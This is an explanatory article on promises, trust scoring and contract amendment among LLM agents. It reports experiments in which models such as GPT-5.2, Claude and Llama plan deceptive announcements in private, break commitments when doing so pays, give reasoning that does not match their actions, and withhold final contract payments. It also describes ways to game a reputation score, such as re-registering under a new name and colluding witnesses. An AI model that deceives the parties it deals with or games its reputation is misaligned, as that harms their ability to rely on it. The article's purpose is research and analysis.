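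Second, each company consents to an exact text. The software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and attaches each confirmation to that code. If the parties change the fee from 50 to 60, earlier confirmations no longer count. Neither silence nor a message that approval is pending counts as consent. The software also works out who has to confirm, so the agent proposing the amendment can't leave out a party that might object. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) has a similar rule for software projects, where approval covers only the exact change under review.

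Third, the new version must settle every outstanding commitment, including the buyer's payment, which isn't due yet. The software takes the list from the ledger of commitments in force, not from the proposal. There are five ways to settle an old commitment:

- **Carry** it into the new version unchanged.
- **Discharge** it because the debtor has done what it owed.
- **Excuse** it under a rule in the contract.
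- Record a **breach**.
- **Waive** it, which is a release by someone with authority to give one.

To change the terms, the parties end the old commitment and create its replacement in the same step. After the road closure, they might keep the payment commitment and replace the delivery and carriage commitments with ones that have later deadlines. The software applies all the changes together, so no company is left working from only some of them.

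### Results for the contract system

Taking the list from the ledger is the rule with the best evidence. In 50 cases designed around leaving out an existing commitment, agents reached the correct final outcome in 37 (74%) with this rule and 16 (32%) without it. In 50 ordinary cases, they reached it in 30 with or without the rule. All the agents ran on one model, Qwen3.6-35B, in simulated businesses, with at most 37 rounds per case.

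In 24 of the 50 difficult cases, only the agents with the rule succeeded. Agents without it failed at the closing checks in seven of those cases, but in the other 17 they had already got stuck in a loop or stopped early. The result therefore depends on how this model responded to the software's feedback as well as on the rule blocking bad amendments at the end. In a later audit of ten new difficult cases, agents succeeded in nine with the rule and nine without it.

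Other parts of the system did less well:

- Including commitments that weren't yet due appeared to hurt. Agents succeeded in 1 of 50 difficult cases with this rule and 10 of 50 without it. The logs don't show whether the rule blocked legitimate progress or the agents without it took unsafe shortcuts.
- Putting all changes into effect together made no measurable difference, because no agent succeeded in any of the 50 difficult cases, with or without the rule.
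- In an earlier test of versions and settlements, the software accepted only 1 of 62 proposed amendments. Most of the rest used a settlement that wasn't on the list, such as "postponement".
- The full system produced correct results in 53 of 477 cases, and a rival implementation built from separate modules did so in 54.

The audit found one avoidable cause of failure. In all 40 of its runs that tested commitments not yet due, the agents' first request for confirmation of the freight fee named the buyer as the party owed, while most of the proposals named the logistics company. The system rejected the mismatch but had been set to issue only one confirmation, so the agents couldn't correct it and every run failed. A system that checks consent carefully also needs a clear way for agents to correct mistakes.

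Wang and colleagues also report one complete run, from the first offer to the final signatures. At time 64, the companies agreed on 75 units, with delivery due at time 65. Transport took two time units, so the deadline was impossible to meet, but the software had checked only that it was in the future. The first 20 units arrived late, at time 72, and the original route closed. The companies then agreed on a new route, an extra freight fee and a deadline of 109. The buyer waived the earlier lateness, the 20 units already delivered counted toward the new version, and the other 55 arrived at time 100. The run shows that agents can complete the process, but not how often they do, because the researchers used a familiar case and stopped development after a success.

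### Steps for a safe release and a safe amendment

Nobody has tested the following procedures as a whole, but each step addresses a failure described above. Before R drops the table, its software should:

1. Identify the sender from its account or digital signature. A name in a message isn't enough, and *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) lists accepting superficial signs of identity among the known failures of assistants.
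2. Find the exact commitment and check that the sender has standing over it.
3. If the sender doesn't have standing, keep the commitment open and ask W.
4. If the sender does, record who released R and when, tell W, cancel any scheduled work and free the capacity.
5. Check the status again immediately before any delivery, and refuse to send a table that W has cancelled.
6. Treat "go ahead after all" as a new request, with a new number and a new check of R's capacity.

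If R instead wants to move the table to 15:00 and W would then need until 17:00 for the report, the parties should:

1. Identify the commitment and version that the database failure affects, and check whether the agreement already allows a delay.
2. Have software list every outstanding commitment and everyone whose rights would change.
3. Draft a complete new version that settles each commitment, using a list of permitted settlements that the agents can see.
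4. Check that R and W can meet the new deadlines.
5. Get every affected party to confirm the same text, and ask again after any edit.
6. Put all the changes into effect together, and follow the old version until then.

E has to be one of those parties. If R and W moved the table to 15:00 between themselves, W's commitment to E would expire at 14:00. If E hasn't confirmed by 14:00, the old version still applies and R is late.

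## Judging whether promises were kept and estimating reliability

Suppose R's log shows that R sent the table at 13:59, but the table reaches W at 14:02 with two of its 40 figures wrong. R's owner can argue that R kept its promise because it sent 40 figures before the deadline, while W's owner can argue that R broke it because W had no table at 14:00 and had to correct two figures. E received W's report on time and has no grounds for complaint.

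Promise theory calls each of these judgements an assessment. In *Quantitative Promise Theory* (Burgess, 2026), any agent that knows about a promise can assess it, whether as the promiser, the receiver or a witness. Each uses its own information, standards and clock. An assessment also depends on how often the agent checks. If W checks for messages only at 13:50 and 14:05, it can't tell a table that arrived at 13:55 from one that arrived at 14:04, unless the messages carry reliable time stamps.

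The parties can prevent some disagreements by agreeing in advance whose clock to use, whether the deadline applies to sending or to arrival, and how many errors a table may contain. A witness can help resolve others. For example, a checking program with access to R's database could confirm that 38 figures match it, but could not determine whether R should have used a better database.

### What a merged score hides

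If one owner owes the other a refund, they need a single answer about whether the promise was kept. But W can use its own assessment to decide whether to rely on R again, and it loses information if it merges that assessment with everyone else's.

*Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2009) defines trust as one agent's expectation, between 0 and 1, that another agent will keep a promise. Each agent has a separate trust value for each other agent and each type of promise. The paper also describes a way to combine these values into a "community trust" score for each agent. An agent's score is proportional to the sum of the trust values it receives, each weighted by the score of the agent that gave it.

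In Bergstra and Burgess's example, eight agents deal with each other and rate promises to pay bills. Agent 8 scores 1.00, agent 7 scores 0.65 and agent 6 scores 0.55. Agents 1 to 5 are suppliers that never promised to pay anyone, so they score zero even though none of them has broken a promise. Their ratings of agents 6 and 7 therefore carry no weight. Removing agent 8 raises agent 6's score to 0.91 without any change in its behaviour, partly because the method always gives the top agent a score of 1.

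Anyone who saw only the merged scores couldn't tell an agent with no record from one that never pays. A merged score also hides differences in what the raters need. Suppose R's tables are accurate but often late. A client who reads them the next day might rate R at 0.9, while W, which has a deadline, rates it at 0.4. The average of 0.65 is too low for the client and too high for W.

### Estimating reliability from a record

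W has to classify each promise as kept or broken before it can use its own assessments to estimate reliability. For instance, it could count a table as on time if it arrives within five minutes of the deadline, and keep separate records for punctuality and accuracy. It shouldn't count the 40 figures in a table as 40 promises, because one misread column can make many of them wrong.

The usual next step is the Beta Reputation System, which Jøsang and Ismail proposed in 2002 and *Personalized multi-faceted trust modeling to determine trust links in social media* (2021) summarises. It treats R as having some fixed but unknown chance p of keeping a promise:

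1. Before there is any evidence, W treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This starting assumption is a uniform prior.
2. For each promise R keeps, W multiplies the weight on every value of p by p. For each broken promise, it multiplies the weight by 1 − p.
3. After 18 kept promises and 2 broken ones, the weight on each value is proportional to p¹⁸(1 − p)². This curve is a beta distribution, with parameters α = 18 + 1 = 19 and β = 2 + 1 = 3.
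4. W's estimate is the average of the distribution, α/(α + β).

The whole procedure comes down to one line:

estimate = (kept + 1) / (kept + broken + 2)

| R's record | Estimate | Chance that p is below one half |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/2 = 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 of 2 kept | 3/4 = 0.75 | 12.5% |
| 18 of 20 kept | 19/22 = 0.86 | about 0.01% |

A perfect record on two promises therefore gets a lower estimate than a good record on twenty. This is sensible because an agent that usually breaks its promises could easily keep two in a row, as the last column shows.

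The calculation assumes that every promise is of the same kind. Suppose R has also kept 3 of 10 promises to write summaries. Pooling the two records gives 22/32, or about 0.69, which is too low for tables (0.86 on their own) and much too high for summaries (0.33). This is why Bergstra and Burgess's rule is to rate each type of promise separately, although very narrow types leave W with hardly any evidence about each.

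It also assumes that R's behaviour doesn't change, so a failure a year ago counts as much as one this morning. Some versions of the system discount old evidence, according to *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014). Burgess gives a simple rule for doing this that needs very little memory:

new average = λ × old average + (1 − λ) × latest result

W can give older results less weight by multiplying its counts by a forgetting factor λ, a number below 1, before it adds each new result. With λ = 0.9, an 18-of-20 record gives an estimate of 0.88 if R's two failures came first and 0.73 if they came last. The drawback is that W's counts then never total more than ten, so even a supplier that never fails can't get an estimate above 11/12, or about 0.92.

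### Reliability along a graph

Suppose E has promised a client an edited version of W's report. The client now depends on three promises in series: R's table, W's report and E's edited version. If each agent keeps its promise 90% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that the client gets anything is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

With a second research agent, Q, that is also 90% reliable and fails independently of R, W gets a table 99% of the time. The chance for the whole chain is then:

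0.99 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.80

If Q fails whenever R does, W still gets a table only 90% of the time and the chain's reliability stays at 0.73. If Q fails in half the cases where R fails, the chain's reliability rises to 0.77.

Bergstra and Burgess give the general formulas for these combinations. In this example, W's 0.9 must be the rate at which it delivers a report when it has a table. If E counts every missing report against W, including those where no table arrived, the multiplication counts R's failures twice. Commitment records help E avoid this because they mark W's commitment as expired, rather than violated, when the table never arrives.

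The figure of 0.99 is also correct only if W can tell a good table from a bad one. That is easy if one table never arrives, but if two tables arrive and disagree, W knows only that at least one is wrong.

### When copies of a model fail together

Two suppliers that run on the same language model may misread an ambiguous column heading in the same way, and both will stop if the model's provider has an outage. With three suppliers, W could take the majority answer for each figure, but this helps less if the suppliers often make the same mistake.

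Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how independently LLM-written programs fail. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems, and the researchers kept those that passed three basic tests. They simulated majority votes among three or five programs. On average, single programs were fully correct 88% of the time, votes among three 90%, and votes among five 91%. The table shows the improvement from voting as a share of the improvement expected if failures were independent.

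| | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| From the same model | 27% | 24% |
| From different models | 44% | 44% |

Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so an owner who runs three copies of one model with different instructions shouldn't expect independent answers. But same-model groups were more reliable overall than mixed groups (94% against 91% in groups of five), probably because the best models wrote more of the programs that passed the basic tests. Copies of a very good model can therefore be more reliable than a mixture of weaker ones, even though the extra copies add less than independent suppliers would.

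The models in that study, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old. Newer ones may not do better, since *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors overlap more as they become more capable. The paper also explains that buying models from different companies is only a partial remedy, because the companies train on much of the same public text, sometimes build on the same base models or on each other's outputs, and test against the same benchmarks.

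In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote did not always select it. Voting helped more in another experiment, cited in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, where votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

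W can measure the overlap between its own suppliers. Nogueira and colleagues compare the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance:

expected shared failures = (R's failures × Q's failures) / number of tests

Suppose R and Q each fail on 10 of the same 100 requests. If their failures were independent, W would expect them to fail together on one request. If they fail together on six, Q would succeed on only four of the ten requests that R fails, and W's chance of getting a table is 0.94 instead of 0.99. W can't make this comparison for new suppliers because they have no shared record. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a measure for this situation. It estimates how alike two models are from their answers to unrelated prompts, and doesn't require anyone to know the right answers.

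### Trust as a rate of checking

W also has to decide how closely to watch R before the deadline. Burgess and Dunbar (2025) split trust into two quantities in *A Quantitative Model Of Trust as a Predictor of Social Group Sizes*, using a model they first published in 2024. Trustworthiness summarises how well an agent has kept its promises so far. Attentiveness is the rate at which another agent checks on it, and checking takes work. They relate the two by analogy with physics, in which stored energy can become energy of motion.

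In *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, Burgess writes the relation for a receiver like this:

trust gap = ½ρv² + accepted risk

The trust gap is W's assessment of its own side of the exchange minus its assessment of R's. The rate of checking is v, and ρ stands for how much each interaction involves W. Solving for v gives:

v = √(2 × (trust gap − accepted risk) / ρ)

Suppose W accepts no risk and checks on R four times an hour when the gap is 0.4. If R's record improves and the gap falls to 0.1, W needs to check only twice an hour, because the checking rate scales with the square root of the gap. W can also check less often by accepting more risk. If W rates R's side above its own, it doesn't need to check at all.

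It makes sense to watch unreliable suppliers more closely, but the square root comes from matching physical units, not from observing promises. The evidence for the model is that it closely fits the sizes of groups formed by about 200,000 Wikipedia users. Burgess and Dunbar found that people gathered around a page to contest each other's changes and left when the arguments became too tiring. On their reading, users who trusted each other would have had no reason to keep coming back. That supports the link between mistrust and attention, but group sizes can't show whether W should check twice or three times an hour. They also interpret one number in the model as the fraction of promises kept, but they chose it to fit the curve rather than by counting promises.

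*Quantitative Promise Theory* instead uses probabilities directly. Burgess defines the probability of keeping a promise as the probability that a particular observer will judge it kept, given that one agent offered it and the other accepted it. R therefore has no single true reliability, and W and V can have different estimates without either being mistaken.

He also compares how an agent acts with and without a promise. An honest agent should be at least as likely to deliver a table if it has promised it, while a dishonest agent may be less likely to. The comparison helps distinguish how reliable an agent is from how informative its promises are. If R delivers 86% of the tables it promises and 84% of those it only says it will try to compile, W can rely on R but learns little from whether R promised.

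### Asking other agents

A new client has no record of its own, so it may ask agents that have dealt with R. Bergstra and Burgess describe this kind of reputation as a rumour, which may change each time someone passes it on. Even if W trusts V, and V trusts R to keep its promises to V, W can't conclude from this alone that R will keep its promises to W.

One policy is to multiply the reliability a witness reports by the trust placed in that witness's reports. If witness V reports that supplier R is 90% reliable and W gives V's reports a trust value of 0.5, W's estimate for R is 0.45. But this treats an unreliable witness as evidence of an unreliable supplier. If W's trust in V's reports were 0, even a glowing report would reduce W's estimate for R to 0, when W should ignore the report.

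An older model handles this better. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, set out to help self-interested agents in large open systems, where an agent often has to deal with near strangers that may let it down. It extends the Beta Reputation System, and *Explaining reputation assessments* (2020) describes how it works:

1. W calculates a beta estimate from its own record with R.
2. W calculates its confidence, which is the share of the beta distribution that lies close to the estimate. If "close" means within 0.1, W's confidence is 34% after 2 of 2 promises and 86% after 18 of 20.
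3. If the confidence is below a threshold, W asks witnesses for their records. With a threshold of 80%, it would ask only in the 2-of-2 case.
4. W looks at how accurate each witness's earlier reports turned out to be and discounts the new ones accordingly.
5. W adds the discounted reports to its own record and calculates a new estimate.

Suppose W has a record of 2 of 2 and V reports 45 of 50. Taken at face value, V's report would raise the estimate from 0.75 to 48/54, or 0.89. If V has been so inaccurate that W counts its report at a tenth of its weight, the estimate is 7.5/9, or 0.83. A worthless report leaves it at 0.75. (TRAVOS calculates the discount in a more complicated way.)

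The method needs witnesses' counts, not just their percentages, because "90% reliable" could describe ten promises or ten thousand. It also needs some history with each witness, which a complete newcomer won't have. According to *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, TRAVOS also assumes that agents' behaviour stays the same over time.

### Manipulating the score

Once a score affects who gets work, agents and their owners have a reason to manipulate it. The simplest way is to register again under a new name. If R has kept 3 of 10 promises, its estimate is 0.33, but a new name would raise it to 0.50. W can remove this advantage by starting newcomers at 0.25, as if each had broken two promises and kept none. An honest newcomer would then have to keep two promises to reach 0.50, so W should start it on small jobs.

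The record is better attached to the company that owns the agent, since a company is harder to replace than a username. FIRE, another trust model from 2006, also uses an agent's role and certified references from its past partners. *State of the art of Trust and Reputation Systems in E-Commerce Context* (2017) notes that FIRE's designers had newcomers in mind. References are useful, but agents will show only the good ones.

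Witnesses can also lie. V might give R a bad report to keep R's capacity for itself. *A Dynamic Model for Sharing Reputation of Sellers among Buyers* (2012) distinguishes between reports that exaggerate upwards, those that exaggerate downwards and those that state the opposite of the truth. It also points out that paying agents more for satisfactory reports doesn't verify the reports.

Discounting a witness's reports according to its past accuracy, as TRAVOS does, is a good defence against habitual liars. Some systems also score witnesses by how often they agree with the majority, but that fails if one company runs most of the witnesses under different names. Neither method catches a witness that is honest for months and then lies once when it matters. To guard against this, W should ask for evidence, such as delivery receipts signed by both R and its client, and count all witnesses from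 one owner as one. Two colluding companies could still sign false receipts, so W should give more weight to its own experience as that experience accumulates.

R can also raise its score misleadingly, without lying, by making easy promises. If it keeps 100 promises to look up a single figure and breaks both of its promises to compile a table, the pooled estimate of its reliability is 101/104, or 0.97, while the estimate for tables alone is 1/4. The best remedy is to keep separate records for each type and size of promise, and to count only promises that a client accepted and needed. Vague promises are also suspect, because R can hardly fail to deliver "some figures this afternoon".

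An agent could deliver 40 ordinary tables as promised and then break one very valuable promise, and even a careful record of its past behaviour can't rule this out. Whether the agent gains by breaking the promise depends on how much future business it would lose, and experiments have measured how much reputation discourages such behaviour. A language model's behaviour can also vary with its incentives, so a record from cases where the agent had no reason to cheat is weak evidence about cases where it does.

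The distortion most specific to language-model agents can occur without dishonesty. Suppose R's owner replaces the underlying model to save money or to get a newer one. R keeps its name and its estimate of 0.86, although the new model has no record of keeping promises. If the new model then fails three times in a row, the plain count still gives 19/25, or 0.76. With a forgetting factor of 0.9 and the earlier failures spread evenly, the estimate falls to about 0.61. Discounting older results therefore helps, but by then W has already lost three tables.

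Burgess suggests treating an abrupt change in an agent's promises as the start of a new period, and a change of model can be treated the same way. R's owner should promise to announce any change to the model, its instructions or its tools, and W should store the version with each result. When a new version arrives, W can give the old evidence a tenth of its weight, which turns 18 of 20 into 1.8 of 2 and gives an estimate of 0.70. W should also recheck whether R and Q fail together, because *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends repeating that measurement whenever a model changes, and R's new model may be the one Q already uses.

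An owner may not announce the change, so W can also send R a few small requests each week whose answers W already has. A sudden change in the replies would be a reason to ask R's owner what happened. However, a new model could answer all of these requests correctly and still be worse at compiling tables.

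## How often language-model agents break promises when it pays

R may have kept 18 of its 20 promises only because it never had anything to gain by breaking them. Suppose that at 13:00 another client offers R's owner twice W's price for the next hour of R's time. R can still compile W's table, so its promise isn't empty, but R's owner would now earn more if R broke it.

Researchers have mostly studied this situation with simple games, because the payoffs show exactly who gains from a breach. Two linked studies use the same six:

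| Game | Each agent chooses | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma | Whether to volunteer | Volunteers get 0 and the others get 1, but everyone gets −5 if nobody volunteers |
| Diner's dilemma | A cheap or an expensive dish | The cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2, the expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8, and the diners split the bill equally |
| El Farol bar | To go or stay at home | Going pays 10 if fewer than half go and −5 otherwise, and staying pays 0 |
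| Fishing | To catch 0–5 fish | Agents keep their catch, but everyone gets 0 if the total exceeds three fish per agent |
| Public goods | To give 0–5 of its 5 tokens | Agents keep the rest and share 1.5 times the total given |
| Weakest link | 0–5 units of effort | 3 × the lowest effort in the group − 2 × the agent's own effort |

### Four kinds of breach

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in groups of three to five agents. Only one agent in each group was a real model. The researchers told it what it and the others had supposedly announced, then asked what it would do. They asked each model five times about each possible combination of announcements and counted its most common answer. The instructions told the model to maximise its own payoff, and there was no penalty for breaking a promise.

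The researchers compared each breach with what would have happened if the model had kept its promise, assuming that the other agents kept theirs. This gives four kinds:

- A win-win breach benefits the agent and leaves the group no worse off.
- A selfish breach benefits the agent and harms the group.
- An altruistic breach helps the group without benefiting the agent.
- A sabotaging breach helps neither.

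Suppose three agents are fishing, so the lake can bear a total catch of 9. The model has announced that it will catch 2 fish, and the other two agents have announced 4 each. If they all keep their promises, the total is 10 and nobody gets anything.

| Model catches | Total | Model gets | Lake | Kind of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | Survives | Altruistic |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | Survives | Win-win |
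| 2 | 10 | 0 | Collapses | None (promise kept) |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 11–13 | 0 | Collapses | No effect on anyone |

If the model had announced 1 fish and then caught 2, it would have destroyed a healthy lake and lost its own catch, which would be a sabotaging breach. A selfish breach isn't possible in this game because nobody can profit from a collapsed lake. It is possible in the public goods game, where three agents that each give all 5 tokens get 7.5 each. If one of them gives nothing, it gets 10 and the other two get 5 each.

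Some breaches labelled "win-win" would leave every agent worse off if all of them did the same. Suppose three agents have each announced that they will catch 1 fish. If one catches 5 instead, the total is 7, so its breach counts as win-win. But if all three follow the same reasoning, they catch 15 fish, the lake collapses, and they lose even the one fish each would have had. Agents that run on the same model are especially likely to reason alike.

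### What the 56.6% figure measures

On average, the models broke 56.6% of their promises, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Group size made little difference.

This average is difficult to interpret because the announcements weren't the models' own. The researchers tried every possible announcement, so a model that ignored the one it was assigned would choose differently from it in half of the cases with two options and in five sixths of the cases with six. Across three games of each type, it would break 66.7% of its promises. GPT-5-mini's rate was exactly 66.7%, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were close to it. For these models, the experiment mostly shows that an announcement in the prompt had little influence on what they did. This makes the announcements unreliable, but it isn't evidence that the models decided to deceive.

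According to Shi and colleagues, models made a win-win breach in 72.9% of the cases where one was possible, but a selfish breach in only 38.4%, which suggests that they were less willing to harm others. The results for individual games don't support this very well. In the diner's dilemma, a model that has promised to order the cheap dish can always gain at the group's expense by ordering the expensive one. The models did so in about 76% of such cases, and five of the nine, including GPT-5, did so every time. In the public goods game, the equivalent figure was about 66%. The overall average seems to be lower because it includes games in which selfish breaches were rare or impossible.

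Shi and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 to rate the reasoning behind 20,428 breaches. In 49.6% of them, the agent never mentioned its announcement, and in another 4.3% it mentioned the announcement but didn't acknowledge departing from it. GPT-5-nano, for example, announced it would take 1 fish, then took 5 after calculating only that the lake would survive. Only 16% of the explanations described the breach openly or treated it as strategy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 justified one breach by pointing out that "there's no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules".

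The researchers conclude that most of this promise-breaking is unreflective, but the result depends heavily on two small models. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano did not mention the announcement in more than 80% of their breaches, and without them the overall figure falls from 49.6% to about 38%. The prompt also asked for only brief reasoning, and some companies, including OpenAI, filter the reasoning that outsiders can see. A model's explanation may also not match its action. In one case, Qwen3-30B wrote that catching any fish would violate its promise, concluded that 0 was the best choice, and then caught 5.

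### Promises the models made themselves

Shi and colleagues expected that models willing to break assigned promises would also break their own. A companion study tests this. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, put five agents in each game and had them play ten rounds. Each round went as follows:

1. Each agent privately wrote down what it intended to do and what it would announce.
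2. The agents made their announcements in turn, and each could see the earlier ones.
3. Each agent saw all the announcements and chose its action.
4. The agents learned what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. They saw their own ratings again when planning the next round.

The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. The table shows how often each model broke its announcements when all five agents ran on that model. The figures in brackets give the share of breaches in which the private plan already differed from the announcement.

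| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 96.7% (100%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (100%) |
| El Farol bar | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Fishing | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.2% (28%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29.2% (4%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| Public goods | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| Weakest link | 15.3% (76%) | 0.0% (none) | 25.0% (75%) |

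The models broke their own promises in about 70% of cases in the first round and 44% in the last. The game mattered at least as much as the model. Across games, Claude's rate of broken promises ranged from 0% to 61.9% and Llama's from 10.2% to 98.6%. (The paper's introduction and conclusion give a range of 0% to 98.6% for "the same model", but this combines Claude's lowest rate with Llama's highest.) Claude broke no promises in the weakest link game but most of them in the volunteer's dilemma, so a client that had seen it play only one of these games would have misjudged its reliability in the other.

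Across all the games, agents had already planned about 79% of their breaches in private. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that half of all breaches came without any mention of a promise, because the two experiments asked for different things. In the ten-round games, the researchers asked each agent separately what it would do and what it would say, which may suggest to the agent that the two can differ. They also showed the agent its plan again just before it acted. The plans are good evidence that models can make and carry out a deceptive plan when asked to plan, but weaker evidence that they would make one without being asked.

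GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma was the main exception. It usually announced what it planned to do, then changed its plan after the others announced theirs. An agent that does this may have been sincere when it made the promise, so checking its intentions beforehand wouldn't have helped.

### Changes over ten rounds

Shi and colleagues found four patterns over time:

- Some rates stayed high. GPT broke at least 90% of its announcements in every round of the diner's dilemma, and Llama at least 95% in every round of El Farol.
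- Some fell quickly. Claude's rate in the diner's dilemma dropped from 100% in the first round to 6% in the second, then mostly stayed between 12% and 28%.
- Some fell gradually. Llama went from 72% to 10% in the weakest link game, and Claude from 95% to 41% in fishing.
- One rose. GPT's rate in the volunteer's dilemma went from 10% in the first round to 33% in the last, as it learned that others would volunteer.

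A falling rate of broken promises means that the announcements became more accurate, which an agent can achieve without treating anyone better. Claude agents ordered the expensive dish almost every time in all ten rounds and got 2 each, though they would have got 3 each if they had all ordered the cheap one. At first they announced the cheap dish, but later they mostly announced the expensive one.

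The public goods game shows the difference more clearly. GPT and Claude agents both broke nearly all their announcements at first, but kept more than 90% of them by the end. GPT agents finished with payoffs of about 5 each, the amount they get if nobody gives anything, so they were keeping their word by announcing and giving almost nothing. Claude agents' payoffs rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so they had also begun to give more.

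A high rate of breaches can also be harmless, or even good for everyone. In the diner's dilemma, Llama agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They broke 98.4% of their announcements and got an average of 2.99 each, almost the best result the group could achieve. GPT agents broke about as many by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, and got an average of 2.00. The breach rate alone doesn't distinguish these two behaviors.

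Llama's pattern worked less well in El Farol, where its agents said they would go to the bar and then stayed home. This harmed nobody, but the bar was almost always empty and the agents' average payoff was 0.01, although two of the five could have gone and received 10 each.

An agent that breaks its word is hard to plan around, even when the breach benefits the other agent. If R tells W that it can't supply a table and then delivers one at 14:00, W gets more than R promised, but it may already have paid someone else for the same figures. The Llama agents in the diner's dilemma did well, yet they gave each other an average trust score of 1.07 out of 5.

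### When models read announcements differently

Agents that belong to different companies will often run on different models, so Shi and colleagues also mixed the models. The largest losses at another agent's expense were in the diner's dilemma. These are the average payoffs per round when one agent announced first and the other four ran on a different model:

| One agent | Other four | The one agent gets | Each of the four gets |
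|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| GPT | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| GPT | Claude | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The researchers attribute this to differences in how the models interpret announcements. Llama treats them as binding, so it orders the cheap dish when the others say they will. GPT and Claude consider them nonbinding and order the expensive dish anyway, leaving Llama to pay for part of it. The losses appeared in the first round and persisted through all ten. Announcing last, after hearing everyone else, made Llama's results worse: 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

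This explanation fits the GPT groups fairly well, since the GPT agents broke 79% of their announcements. It fits the Claude groups poorly. When Llama announced first, the four Claude agents broke only 14% of their announcements, so Llama lost the most to agents that mostly did what they announced. Llama's action matched Claude's announcements 55% of the time, while Claude's actions matched Llama's 80% of the time. If Llama were treating announcements as binding, the first figure should be higher than the second. And when two Llama agents joined three GPT agents, the reported payoffs favoured Llama, 4.38 to 1.53.

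A simpler explanation for some of these losses is that Llama tends to order the cheap dish whatever the others announce, as it did in games with other Llama agents. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by changing only what the other agents announce.

Either way, W can't assume that R's model gives "I'll send the table by 14:00" the same weight as its own does, so the two owners should test their agents together before relying on them. They should also check each side's results, not just the trust scores. When one GPT agent joined four Claude agents, everyone ordered the expensive dish and got 2.00, but the Claude agents' trust in the GPT agent averaged 4.06 out of 5 over the last five rounds because its announcements had become accurate.

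### A very different result from a repeated game

A later experiment found far fewer broken promises. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had pairs of agents play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma without knowing how long the game would last. After each round, the agents could message each other about what they would do next. In 10% of cases the software reversed an agent's chosen action, so neither agent could be sure whether the other had defected on purpose.

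Agents told only to maximise their own payoff broke 1.1% of their promises to cooperate, while agents told to deceive broke 84%. The first group didn't always cooperate, but when they were going to defect they generally said so. Messaging also made them more forgiving. After both agents had defected, the chance that a payoff-maximising agent would return to cooperation rose from 9% without messages to 22% with them.

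An agent that breaks a promise in this game is likely to lose its partner's cooperation. Deceptive agents averaged 1.69 per round against payoff-maximising partners, while payoff-maximising agents averaged 2.33 with each other. Deceptive agents did much better in a four-agent public goods game, where the victims couldn't exclude the deceiver from what they shared. A deceptive agent grouped with three agents instructed to be benevolent averaged 7.13 per round, while the other three averaged 1.38.

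The experiment used only one small model, Gemma 3 12B, so the larger models in the other studies might not behave as well in the same game. Still, it shows that a desire for the highest payoff doesn't always lead to broken promises. It gives another reason not to rely on a model's stated reasoning. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the deceptive agents' private reasoning, it did no better than chance at predicting which promises the agents would break.

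### Newer models and longer jobs

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested newer models than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which have since been replaced. Their task was also closer than ordering dinner to R and W's situation, which involves supplying a table of figures. In their simulation, a customer and a caterer carry out a contract over 11 weeks, with payments and deliveries in alternate weeks. Ingredient prices can change, and food can spoil or get lost on the way.

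The models were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each played both roles in 180 contracts that the researchers had prepared, again with instructions to maximise its own payoff. Each model's partner was a program that kept the contract as long as the model did. The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and the role.

GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a customer, broke contracts at the highest rate. It usually paid on time until all the food had arrived, then withheld the last payment. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 broke 42% of contracts, GPT-5.6 Sol 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 16%. In one game, Claude delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then stopped because it would lose less money that way.

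Some breaches by suppliers were unavoidable because deliveries could be lost. But a supplier program written to comply whenever possible broke only 2.8% of contracts, and the models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones. A preliminary analysis, which used a language model to examine the models' reasoning, classed 94% of customers' breaches and 56% of suppliers' breaches as deliberate.

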